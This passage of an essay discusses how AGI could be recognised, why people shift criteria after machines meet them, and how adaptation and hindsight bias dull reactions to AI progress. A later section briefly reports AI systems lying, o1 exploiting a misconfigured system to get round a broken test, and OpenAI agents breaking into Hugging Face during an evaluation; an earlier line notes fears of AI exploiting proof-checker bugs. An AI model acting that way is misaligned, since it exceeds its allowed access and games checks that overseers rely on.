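- The code compiles, as dozens of people had found.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one.
- The proof is valid, according to several independent checkers.

The verdict was quick because most of the preparation was already done. The statement was part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts had examined it carefully. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had set out the four questions eight days before the release. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes building a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. He built it after AI models had helped expose bugs in Lean's checkers and some people had begun to worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics.

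Even in mathematics, stating the criterion can be the hardest part. The Xena post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The proof assistant Lean counts zero as a natural number, so setting a, b and c to zero disproves it. Errors are much harder to find in longer statements. One recent AI-written proof classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

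The certificate also shows only that the theorem is true, not who deserves credit for proving it. The Lean community congratulated Alpöge, while Breitner calls the proof "AI-written". Whether an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis still depends on how much human help is allowed.

### What would a quick verdict on AGI require?

Recognising AGI would require an equivalent of the statement in Mathlib, agreed before anyone knew the results. It would have to specify the tasks, the human baseline, the pass mark and what help a system may have. People who expect to disagree about the verdict should write these terms together, as Kurzweil and Kapor did for their bet. They can do this even if the boundary of AGI is vague, because they only have to choose a line within it.

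Evaluators would also need a fixed system to test. Anyone with a powerful enough computer could download Alpöge's proof and run the same checks, but a company can change or withdraw a model at any time. For that reason, Jones and Bergen couldn't use GPT-4.5 in their second experiment. For a hidden model, a company would have to give independent evaluators access to a frozen copy and to the harness it uses internally.

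Checking would still take longer than it did for the proof. One valid proof settles a theorem permanently, but AGI is a claim about a vast range of tasks, and evaluators can try only a sample of them. Suppose the pass mark is success on 90% of tasks. A system that would succeed on 95% of all tasks would need about 100 randomly chosen ones to have an even chance of a statistically significant pass, and a system that would succeed on 91% would need more than 2,000. The systems closest to the pass mark, which are the ones people would argue about, would therefore take the most work to judge.

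If the definition includes learning on the job, evaluators also have to watch the system for several weeks, so they cannot reach a verdict within a day. A few months seems realistic if the tasks and human results are ready beforehand. Burnell and colleagues' framework would still need a pass mark for that, and Hendrycks and colleagues' test would need a fixed set of questions.

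## Why do people change the criteria after machines meet them?

Agreeing on a pass mark in advance only helps if people still accept it after a machine reaches it. AI researchers have complained for decades that people don't. In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck described the AI effect, a recurring pattern in the field in which people stop treating the solution to a problem as evidence of intelligence once a machine can produce it.

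The best-known summary of the effect is "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". The computer scientist Larry Tesler explains in his *CV* that this misquotes him. He said, around 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

The misquotation is about the name of a research field. Route planning began as AI research and is now ordinary software, but people could stop calling it AI without changing their minds about intelligence. Tesler's own version is about intelligence itself. He says many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

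Turing expected a similar reaction from experts. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) quotes his remark that we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in a machine whose behaviour we can explain and predict. This may be one reason he wanted average interrogators rather than experts on machines. Such people are more prone to the opposite mistake of seeing intelligence in a simple program, known as the ELIZA effect.

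### Chess before and after Deep Blue

Chess is an unusually well-documented case because people wrote down what a winning machine would mean long before one existed. The mathematician Claude Shannon chose the game for his paper *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, first presented in 1949, partly because people generally thought that playing it well required thinking. A machine that could do so, he wrote, would force us either to admit that thinking could be mechanised or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

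In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program that could only play chess would be able to beat everyone at it. He thought any program that good would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person. It might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalls finding this far-fetched even at the time. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* also cites Tesler's remark.

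In February 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Kasparov but lost the match. Kasparov wrote in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that one of Deep Blue's moves, a pawn sacrifice he called "a wonderful and extremely human move", had given him his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. Hofstadter drew the opposite conclusion from the same game. He told The Spokesman-Review, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He had changed his mind more than a year before Deep Blue won a match.

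Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted telling students a year earlier that such a win was many years away, and remarked on how many people were now "rushing to assure us" that Deep Blue was not intelligent. They included IBM, which had built it. According to *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, the company contrasted Kasparov's insight and imagination with a machine that merely cranked out billions of possibilities. That number was accurate. Deep Blue could weigh 36 billion outcomes in the three minutes it had for an average move, according to a calculation in a Washington Examiner essay.

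### Do people downgrade what machines can do?

If Tesler was right about the motive, news of progress in AI should make people think less of the abilities that machines have acquired. The psychologists Santoro and Monin tested something close to this in a set of studies published in 2023. Their list of 20 human attributes included ten that AI shares, such as using logic, language and memory, and ten that are distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) reports that 200 people first rated how capable humans and AI were of each, and put humans ahead on all 20, but only slightly ahead on the shared ones.

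In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes higher. In three more experiments, which brought the total to 5,111 participants, Santoro and Monin examined whether any humanlike object would have the same effect and whether people were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They also found that a brief mention of AI's progress was enough to raise the ratings.

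Santoro and Monin had expected people to downgrade the attributes humans share with AI too, but they didn't. People who had just read about AI considered logic as essential to being human as other participants did. Santoro and Monin call their finding the "AI Effect", but it differs from the effect Tesler described, because people gave some attributes more weight without giving others less.

The question was also about being human rather than intelligent. Someone can believe love is essential to being human and still accept that a machine without love is intelligent. The experiments therefore help explain why a conversation about AI might turn to feelings and relationships, but they don't show anyone changing their definition of intelligence. Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT was released, and they wonder whether people who use such tools every day would still react this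 way.

More direct evidence shows that people judge the same work differently if they think a machine made it. *Defending Humankind* describes four experiments with 1,708 participants, who considered an artwork less creative when its label said that AI had made it. The bias was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports a similar result for writing. Observers could easily mistake this double standard for a change of standard over time, since people who praised a poem might find new faults in it after learning that a machine wrote it. Evaluators can prevent this by hiding the source, as Turing did in his game.

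### When failures become rare

Standards can also shift even when people have no position to defend. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments, unrelated to AI, in which people widened a category when examples of it became rarer.

In the first experiment, students at Harvard saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and decided whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots always came from the blue half of the range. For the other, that share fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. As blue dots became scarce, the second group began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

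Levari and colleagues then varied the procedure and repeated it with computer-generated faces and proposals for scientific studies. One borderline proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching.

| What people judged | Participants | Change in how common the category was | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue dots | 21 | 50% to 6% | 12.5 |
| Blue dots, after a warning about the change | 39 | 50% to 6% | 21.7 |
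| Blue dots, with no request to be consistent | 91 in all three versions | 50% to 6% | 22.0 |
| The same, with a request | | 50% to 6% | 27.8 |
| The same, with a request and a cash prize | | 50% to 6% | 15.3 |
| Blue dots, sudden change | 37, including a gradual version | 50% to 6% | 15.3 |
| Blue dots, becoming more common | 22 | 6% to 50% | −8.1 |
| Threatening faces | 48 | 50% to 6% | 4.8 |
| Unethical proposals | 84 | 33% to 4% | 5.1 |

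The coefficient comes from a statistical model of people's answers. It is zero if judgements changed in the same way in both groups, and positive if the category widened. All the coefficients in the table are clearly different from zero, but they can't be compared between dots, faces and proposals. Asking people to be consistent didn't reduce the shift, but offering $10 to the five most consistent participants reduced it by about 30%.

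Later results are mixed. Mühlbauer replicated the colour shift in two experiments, reported in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*. In a March 2026 comment on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page, Lukas Röseler wrote that he had reproduced the first study but that a student he supervised had failed to replicate it with online participants. Clearer Thinking repeated a version in which young women judged whether bodies were overweight, and found no significant effect. Its coefficient was 0.53 with 201 participants, compared with 3.85 with 419 participants in the original experiment. The repeat was a weak test because participants saw very few of the borderline bodies for which the effect was most likely.

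In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues found that their 51 participants widened the category of blue when they received no feedback, as in the original study, but narrowed it when they were told after every dot whether they were right. In a pilot, the widening was 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and the narrowing was twice as large. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they are answering "no" and compensate, while people with feedback notice their false alarms and become more cautious.

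Nobody in these studies judged a machine, so applying them to AI is an analogy. It suggests that as models improve and clear failures become rarer, people will count more borderline answers as failures. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 answers from an old model, of which 40 are clearly bad and 20 are borderline. The reviewer fails the bad answers and half of the borderline ones, for a total of 50 failures. Of 100 answers from a new model, 5 are clearly bad and 20 are borderline. By the old standard the new model would have 15 failures, but if the reviewer now fails 16 of the borderline answers, it has 21. Recorded failures then fall by 29 instead of 35, which understates the model's improvement.

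People who get prompt feedback would instead become more lenient. A programmer who tests all the code a model writes, for example, might become too lenient and overlook the rare mistakes that the tests catch only later. People are more likely to become harsher when they judge essays, advice and conversation, where nobody supplies the right answer.

Two other findings suggest when the effect would be weak. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, discuss the theory that people judge each item against others they have seen recently, and cite a later study by Levari in which adding more extreme examples of the rare category reduced or removed the shift. By analogy, a model that is usually right but occasionally makes an absurd mistake might not make people stricter about its borderline answers. Ammalainen and Eppinger, in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*,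 found in a study of 81 people that those who were more confident in their judgements beforehand were less likely to widen the category, but few people have a confident idea of where AGI begins.

None of this explains the reaction to Deep Blue, because checkmate is not a borderline case. Everyone agreed that the machine had won, but they disagreed about what the win showed.

### When a test deserves to be dropped

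People are often right to change a criterion after a machine meets it. A test of intelligence is a proxy, valued for what its result is supposed to indicate. If a child warms a thermometer on a radiator to avoid school, the parent doesn't have to conclude that the child has a fever, or change the definition of a fever. The thermometer was a good guide to fever only while nobody had another way to raise the reading.

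Chess was a proxy of this kind. A person who becomes world champion has had to learn, plan and concentrate, and could use those abilities elsewhere, so it was natural to assume that a machine would need them too. Deep Blue won by searching through an enormous number of positions, and it could do nothing else. This showed that a machine could play chess that well without having general intelligence.

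Shannon's two options were to admit that machines can think or to restrict the concept of thinking. Hofstadter found a third. He kept the concept and gave up a belief about chess, admitting that his 1979 prediction had been wrong. People ordinarily respond to counterexamples this way, and it would be strange to accuse them of moving the goalposts for it.

Such surprises are hard to avoid in AI. Test designers usually reason from how humans would pass a test, and they can't list every other way to pass it. Once a test becomes famous, developers also have a reason to look for the easiest way to pass, which may not involve the ability the designers had in mind.

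However, this defence requires evidence that the machine lacks the ability, apart from the fact that it is a machine. If we conclude that a task didn't require thought because a computer did it, no computer can ever show thought. Deep Blue's inability to do anything but play chess was such evidence. The complaint that a system is only calculating, or only matching patterns, is not evidence by itself. Monin told Simmons that people who dismiss AI as mimicry ignore how much humans learn by imitation. How a system works is relevant if it gives us reason to expect a failure, which we can then look for.

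An ability can also lose its importance without anyone refuting a test. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) describes how numerical calculation was prominent in intelligence tests of the 1930s, but psychologists gave it less weight after calculating machines became available. The paper argues that people identify intelligence with what is exceptional, so a skill stops counting when everybody has access to it. The change may be sensible in a test for schoolchildren who will have calculators, but it is no reason to deny that machines have matched people at arithmetic.

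### Three checks on a change of criterion

These questions help to distinguish a refuted test from a moved goalpost:

1. Did the person ever say that meeting the criterion would be sufficient? If it was only a minimum requirement or one sign among several, asking for more is not a change.
2. Does the new objection name a failure that somebody could test for?
3. Did anyone state the objection before the result?

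An objection to a criterion can't be strictly required to come before a machine meets it, since nobody can object in advance to a method that nobody foresaw. A late objection can still be correct, but it has to name a testable failure. Otherwise it deserves very little weight. People also tend to misremember what they once expected, so it is best to rely on dated statements.

| Criterion | Did anyone call it sufficient? | Does the objection name a testable failure? | Did anyone state it beforehand? |
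|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | Hofstadter did, in effect | Yes, that the machine can only play chess | Hofstadter's came after its first win |
| Passing a short Turing test | Turing did, but he set no length or pass mark | Yes, that longer questioning by experts would expose it | Yes, decades earlier |
| A near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize did not | Yes, that the model may not learn larger, open-ended skills | Yes, at the launch |

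For the objection that Deep Blue was narrow, chess passes the second check clearly and the third only weakly, so the revision was late but justified. Other objections were much worse. The Spokesman-Review also quoted someone who asked whether the computer worried about boring its wife with the length of the games. That question doesn't identify any failure at chess or at anything else a machine might be useful for.

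Critics have a stronger case on the Turing test than they usually get credit for. Block and Searle published their objections in the early 1980s, and Kurzweil and Kapor had agreed on two-hour interviews by 2002. People who held those views all along have not changed their criteria if five minutes of small talk fails to impress them. Searle's objection does fail the second check, because he thought no conversation, however good, could show understanding. Someone who used to accept the short test and now rejects it has changed position, but can point out that the judges rarely tested knowledge or reasoning.

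GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 is the clearest of the three cases. When ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI, it was repeating a warning from the test's launch, not changing its criterion. Researchers could test its objection by giving Astra an unfamiliar job for several weeks.

The checks work only for a particular person or organisation. Critics as a group can seem to change their minds because different people are speaking at different times. The person who thought chess required intelligence in 1980 may not be the one who asks for a novel today. Hofstadter is a useful example because he put both his views on record. Marcus's ten tasks date from 2024, so he can't have invented them in response to Astra, but he did make the standard harder to meet when he used them in place of the definition he had helped to write in 2025.

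### Lowering the bar

Companies can also loosen a criterion. When Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, he didn't mention the billion-dollar company that his March definition had required. Brockman said "we're there" without showing that Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter.

The same checks also apply to claims of success. A person who announces AGI should have stated the criterion before seeing the result, and should name an achievement that others can verify. Legg's Minimal AGI is a fairly low standard, but he described it while still forecasting its arrival, so he can't be accused of choosing it to fit a model he wanted to promote. Lowering a criterion can also correct a mistake, such as a pass mark that most people in the human baseline would miss.

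Companies sometimes have reason to play down a machine's intelligence. IBM said less about Deep Blue's intelligence than some of the machine's admirers did. According to the introduction published with *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), IBM was reluctant to discuss the machine's "knowledge" in public. IBM was promoting the same kind of computer for jobs such as traffic control, and its customers probably preferred a fast calculator to a machine that thought for itself. OpenAI sells a system that is supposed to do almost anything, so it has more to gain from calling that system general.

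## Why do gains in capability come to seem unremarkable?

People can keep the same criteria, accept that a machine has met them, and still be less impressed than they were by a much weaker machine a few years earlier. Their excitement may have faded, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. Their idea of what is normal may have changed with recent experience, which is called a shifting baseline. Or they may believe they expected the result all along, which is hindsight bias.

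Shifting baselines and hindsight bias are more likely than hedonic adaptation to make someone misjudge how far AI has come, because they change what people believe rather than how they feel. Psychologists have good evidence for all three, but almost none of it is about AI.

### Hedonic adaptation

In *Hedonic Adaptation*, Frederick and Loewenstein (1999) define the term as a reduction in the emotional intensity of good and bad circumstances. They suggest that adaptation protects people from the harm that prolonged strong emotion can do and helps them respond to further changes. For example, a new prisoner is so miserable in a seven-foot cell that a nine-foot one hardly seems better. Once the prisoner is used to the small cell, the extra two feet seem well worth having.

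The psychologist Harry Helson proposed a mathematical theory of adaptation in the 1940s. In his theory, the adaptation level is the level of a stimulus that produces a neutral response, and Helson thought it was an average of what a person had experienced before. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) illustrates this with lifting. An object that feels heavy to someone who has mostly lifted light things can feel light to someone who has done a lot of heavy lifting.

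In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied Helson's theory to happiness. They argued that every improvement in people's lives raises the level that feels neutral, so people constantly need new improvements to stay happy. They called this the hedonic treadmill, and concluded from it that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood".

Helson's average gives a dinner eaten last year as much weight as one eaten last week. Frederick and Loewenstein describe a widely used formula that gives recent experience more weight:

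ALₜ = a × Xₜ₋₁ + (1 − a) × ALₜ₋₁

- ALₜ is today's adaptation level, and ALₜ₋₁ is yesterday's.
- Xₜ₋₁ is what actually happened yesterday.
- a is a number from 0 to 1 that controls how fast the person adapts.

In the simplest version, a person's reaction is today's experience minus today's adaptation level. Suppose someone is used to three hours of sunshine a day, and a is 0.5, so the adaptation level moves halfway towards each day's experience. Tuesday has five hours, two more than the adaptation level, so it feels like a good day. Wednesday has 12 hours and Thursday has four. By Friday the adaptation level is six, so another five-hour day is slightly disappointing. By analogy, a spectacular AI model could make a decent one released soon after seem like a failure.

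Some things are pleasant even when they are no better than usual. An average pizza can still taste good, so Frederick and Loewenstein add a constant to the formula. Likewise, a programmer may be glad every day of a coding assistant that stopped being surprising months ago.

Frederick and Loewenstein also distinguish a shift in the adaptation level from desensitisation. After a shift, people still notice differences, while desensitised people respond less to everything. Someone whose adaptation level has risen might feel nothing about this year's AI model but complain if their employer replaced it with last year's, whereas a desensitised person wouldn't much care which model they had.

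When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company soon restored it for paying customers. These users were not desensitised to the change, but many of them missed the model's personality, so the episode is weak evidence about how people respond to changes in ability.

### Do people always adapt?

The most famous evidence for the hedonic treadmill is a 1978 study by Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 people who had experienced neither. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners took less pleasure than the comparison group in ordinary activities such as talking with a friend.

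This study doesn't show that winning the lottery or becoming paralysed makes no lasting difference to happiness, though people often cite it as proof of both. *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) reports that the accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group, which most psychologists would call a large effect. The groups were also so small that if winning had raised happiness by 0.3 standard deviations, the study would have had only about a one-in-six chance of finding a significant difference. Nobody had measured the participants' happiness before the win or the accident, so the study couldn't show whether it had returned to its earlier level.

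Panel studies are much better evidence because the same people answer questions every year, including before anything happens to them. The largest body of results comes from a German panel that began in 1984.

| Event | What happened to life satisfaction on average |
|---|---|
| Marriage | It rose briefly, then returned to its earlier level |
| Divorce | It fell, and studies disagree about whether it fully recovered |
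| Death of a spouse | It took about eight years to recover, and not quite completely |
| Unemployment | It stayed lower, even after people found new jobs |
| Complete disability | It fell by 1.20 standard deviations, with very little recovery |

Luhmann and Intelisano describe a study that complicates the result for marriage. It compared people who married with similar people who stayed single. Satisfaction fell over the years in both groups, but it stayed higher among those who married. Although the married people had returned to their earlier level, they were apparently still better off than if they had stayed single.

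Averages also don't show how much people differ. Diener and colleagues report that some people were happier many years after marrying, while others were less happy. Over 17 years, 24% of the German participants changed significantly in long-term satisfaction, and 9% changed by about two standard deviations or more. Adaptation is common but often partial, and some people hardly adapt at all.

It would be a mistake to apply a rate of adaptation from these studies to AI, because losing a job is very unlike reading about a new language model. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that psychologists have treated hedonic adaptation too much like sensory adaptation, when it covers many processes, including judgement and ways of coping. If so, people may get used to different things at different speeds and for different reasons.

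### Reactions fade when people can explain an event

*Explaining Away* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2008) proposes a theory that is easier to apply to AI. In this theory, people attend to events that matter to them and that they don't understand, react emotionally to them, and try to explain them. If they can explain an event, they think about it less often and feel less when they do. Wilson and Gilbert use "explain" to mean making sense of an event and its implications, not just finding its cause.

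To test this, they and two colleagues showed people a short version of *Rudy*, an uplifting film about a real college football player. The participants then read two equally pleasant accounts of a man's later life. Some learned which account was about Rudy, while the others knew only that one was about him and the other about a teammate. Both groups were in a good mood right afterwards, but about five minutes later the group that didn't know which account was Rudy's was happier, and its members had thought more about the accounts.

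The same seems to apply to bad news. In a study of people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, those who learned they probably had the gene were upset at first. A year later they had returned to their earlier level of well-being, as had those who got good news. People with inconclusive results were worse off than either group.

This theory suggests two reasons why an advance in AI might leave someone unmoved. The advance may never have mattered to them, as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably wouldn't matter to most people who never use mathematics. Or they may have an explanation that satisfies them, such as that a chatbot only predicts the next word. The explanation doesn't have to be right. In Wilson and Gilbert's example, two people are equally surprised when a tornado destroys their homes, but the one who concludes that it was God's will may be less upset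 as a result.

But the theory also gives a reason to expect people to get used to AI slowly. According to Wilson and Gilbert, people get used to a thing more slowly if it keeps changing, so a television stays interesting for longer than a hammer. A chatbot that gains new abilities every few months is more like the television.

### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a problem he called shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measured losses from there. When the next generation began, stocks were lower, and that lower level became the new standard. A fishery could therefore lose most of its fish without any generation of scientists seeing more than a modest decline.

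Pauly's one-page essay relied on anecdotes, but researchers have since found the pattern among people who fish for a living. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports interviews in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil. Of the older fishermen who used beach nets, 73% recognised that people had overfished one species of shark, while beginners thought the shark was naturally rare there.

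The beginners among these fishermen had never seen the sharks in large numbers, so they had not forgotten anything. Ecologists call this generational amnesia, and distinguish it from personal amnesia, in which people lose track of changes they lived through. Both could affect judgements of AI. A student who started university in 2024 has never studied there without access to a machine that can write an essay. Their lecturer studied without one, but may no longer remember clearly how bad the chatbots of 2021 were.

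Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how quickly people's sense of normal temperatures can shift. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts by 12.8 million people in the United States from between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts about weather and compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for that place and time of year. Counties had warmed or cooled by different amounts since then, so the researchers could see whether people commented less on temperatures they had already experienced for several years.

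When it was already cold, people posted more about the weather if the temperature was 3°C below the old average. In places where this had been happening for more than about five years, they no longer posted more. Unusually hot and humid weather seemed to become unremarkable even sooner, though that estimate is less precise. The results are consistent with people comparing current weather with a baseline from two to eight years earlier, in which years two to four count most.

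Moore and colleagues then checked whether people had stopped minding the weather. They used software to rate the mood of posts that didn't mention weather, and found that extreme temperatures made these posts more negative. They found no sign that this effect faded, even after five to ten years. People had stopped remarking on the temperature but apparently still suffered from it. Similarly, people could stop commenting on chatbots' invented facts but continue to be misled by them.

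It is less clear that AI's abilities become unremarkable for the same reason. If people judged AI against a baseline from two to eight years earlier, their baseline in 2026 would be the systems of 2018 to 2024. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so today's models should still seem extraordinary. Anyone who finds them ordinary must be using a much more recent baseline or have some other reason.

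### Steady progress against a moving baseline

A small example shows what a moving baseline can and can't explain. Suppose the best AI model's score on a test rises by 10 points a year for six years and by 5 points a year after that. One observer compares each new score with the average score of the previous three years. Another expects each year's gain to equal the average gain of the previous three years. The table gives the difference between the actual score and each observer's baseline.

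| Year | Score | Difference from the recent average | Difference from the expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | +20 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | +20 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | +20 | 0 |
| 7 | 65 | +15 | −5 |
| 8 | 70 | +11.7 | −3.3 |
| 9 | 75 | +10 | −1.7 |
| 10 | 80 | +10 | 0 |

While progress is steady, an observer who judges each new score against the recent average is equally surprised every year, because the average rises as fast as the scores but stays behind them. When progress slows, the surprise falls by half, and the observer, used to a gain of 20, may well feel let down even though every new model is the best yet.

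The observer who expects progress to continue is never surprised while it is steady, and is disappointed for three years after it slows. People seem to adapt to what they expect as well as to what they have experienced. Frederick and Loewenstein cite research in which the income people considered sufficient depended partly on what they expected to earn. They also note that prisoners often find the last days of a sentence the most frustrating, perhaps because they have already begun to adapt to the idea of freedom.

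But if progress speeds up, both observers should be more surprised than before. AI progress did speed up after 2024, so a moving baseline can't by itself explain why anyone became less impressed then. Desensitisation could explain it, and so could expectations that rose faster than the technology.

The result also depends on whether people notice differences or ratios. A rise from 10 to 20 doubles the score, while a rise from 50 to 60 increases it by only a fifth, so someone who notices ratios would find equal gains less and less striking. Luhmann and Intelisano describe Helson's average as a geometric mean, which suits comparisons by ratio. But that person should not lose interest in METR's time horizons, because they have been doubling at regular and recently shorter intervals.

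### Hindsight bias

A shifting baseline makes people misjudge how things used to be, and hindsight bias makes them misjudge their own past expectations as well. In the best-known early experiment, which Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth published in 1975, Israeli students were asked before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union to estimate the chances of various outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once.

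After the visits, Fischhoff and Beyth asked the students to recall the probabilities they had given. Students tended to remember higher probabilities than they had written down for events they believed had happened, and lower ones for events they believed hadn't. The error was more common after several months than after two weeks. A 2004 review of 95 studies by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues found a moderate hindsight bias, about 0.39 standard deviations on average.

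The bias could easily affect how people remember their expectations of AI. Todd is on record as giving only a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous mathematical problem by the end of 2027. Someone who made a similar estimate in early 2025 but didn't write it down might now remember thinking such a proof was quite likely.

A memory like that makes the proof less surprising. It also hides a mistake the forecaster could have learned from, so their next forecast may be just as cautious. The bias can also let optimists forget how confident they were about predictions that failed.

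Wilson and Gilbert connect hindsight bias to fading emotions. People start to explain an event as soon as it happens, and an event they can explain seems more predictable. Wilson and Gilbert suggest that this weakens the emotional reaction to the event, but say that researchers had paid little attention to the possibility. Their suggestion is plausible, but someone can also remember their forecast perfectly and still be bored with the result.

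### Has anyone measured adaptation to AI?

Many people say that we get used to AI, but they usually offer observations rather than measurements. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025, Sam Altman wrote that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". In his example, people were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph and soon began to wonder when it would write a beautiful novel. Their expectations rose, but they did not lose interest, since they still wanted more. Altman also has a reason to describe the arrival of very powerful AI as something people will adjust to easily.

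In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), Scott Alexander was more worried. He listed behaviours that people had once considered signs of dangerous AI, such as lying to achieve a goal or trying to hack out of a test environment. AI systems had since done some version of each, and few people were alarmed. In one of his examples, OpenAI's o1 got around a broken cybersecurity test by exploiting a badly configured system.

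Alexander allowed that people might be right to be calm. Each incident looked minor once he knew the details, and he considered whether the original signs had been poor ones. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast, it is reasonable to learn to ignore it, but people who do so may also ignore a real fire. In July 2026, nearly two years after Alexander's essay, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, which was much more serious than what o1 had done.

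No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly tested whether people adapt to gains in AI abilities. Such a study would have to follow the same people through several AI releases and measure their feelings separately from their estimates of what AI can do.

In 2021 Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis reported on 118 people who talked to a chatbot called Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. Participants' ratings of the chatbot and the conversations generally fell as the novelty wore off. Mitsuku relied largely on prewritten rules, so ratings may also have fallen because people noticed how limited and repetitive it was. The experiment shows that reactions to one chatbot can fade quickly, but it didn't test how people react to a system that keeps improving.

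Repeated surveys are less informative than they might seem. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and was still 50% in 2025.

The question can't measure whether people adapted after an initial shock, because everyone would give the same answer as before if their concern and excitement both fell by half. It is also about the use of AI rather than its abilities, so people could give the same answer every year while completely changing their minds about what AI can do.

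Luhmann and Intelisano advise researchers studying life events to take several measurements before and after an event and to include a comparison group. The same approach would work for AI. Researchers could start measuring before a major release and give only some participants access to the new model. Both groups would still hear the news, but comparing them would help to separate getting used to a tool from getting tired of headlines about it.

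### Other reasons for indifference

Some people may be unimpressed by a new model because it makes no difference to them, not because they have adapted to better models. A person who uses a chatbot for recipes and short emails probably got good results in 2024, and better proofs in number theory won't help with those tasks. Even at work, the gains can be smaller than test scores suggest, as Hong found at Epoch AI.

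People may also see more failures as AI improves, because they use it more. Suppose someone asked a chatbot 10 questions a week in 2023, and it got 20% of them wrong. Now they ask 100 a week and it gets 5% wrong. The error rate has fallen by three-quarters, but they see five mistakes a week instead of two. They may also be giving it harder tasks, where each mistake takes more effort to fix.

Inflated claims can make a real improvement disappointing. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman compared talking to it with talking to a PhD-level expert. Many users were unimpressed. METR put the model's time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, up from about an hour and a half for o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. That was a rapid increase of about 50%, but the publicity had led people to expect more.

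The same launch shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Users had already seen o3, so they were comparing the new model with a recent one. They had also heard grand promises, and some had just lost access to GPT-4o, which they preferred. Any of these could have caused the disappointment, and nobody could tell which from the complaints alone.

Researchers could test the explanations separately, because each predicts something different:

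| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Hedonic adaptation | Excitement fades, but the user still judges the model's ability accurately |
| Shifting baseline | The user remembers an old model as better than it was |
| Hindsight bias | The user remembers a forecast as closer to the result than it was |
| No practical benefit | The user does their own tasks no better with the new model |
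| More visible failures | The user reports more mistakes, although the error rate has fallen |
| Inflated claims | People who see the company's claims first are more disappointed by the same model |

More than one of these explanations will often apply to the same person. I suspect the lack of practical benefit explains much of the indifference among people who use AI only occasionally. Shifting baselines seem more likely among heavy users, who have tried every new model and may not remember the older ones well.

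### What helps people to notice change?

Psychologists have found some ways to slow hedonic adaptation. Luhmann and Intelisano describe early evidence that variety and appreciation help, so someone who spends a pay rise on many different things should enjoy it for longer than someone who spends it all on restaurants. In ISSEP's *Bored?*, a researcher reviews experiments from their own laboratory which suggest that people can enjoy a familiar thing more by thinking about it differently, without taking a break from it. Evaluators don't need these methods to recognise AGI, because they can read a test result correctly even when they are bored.

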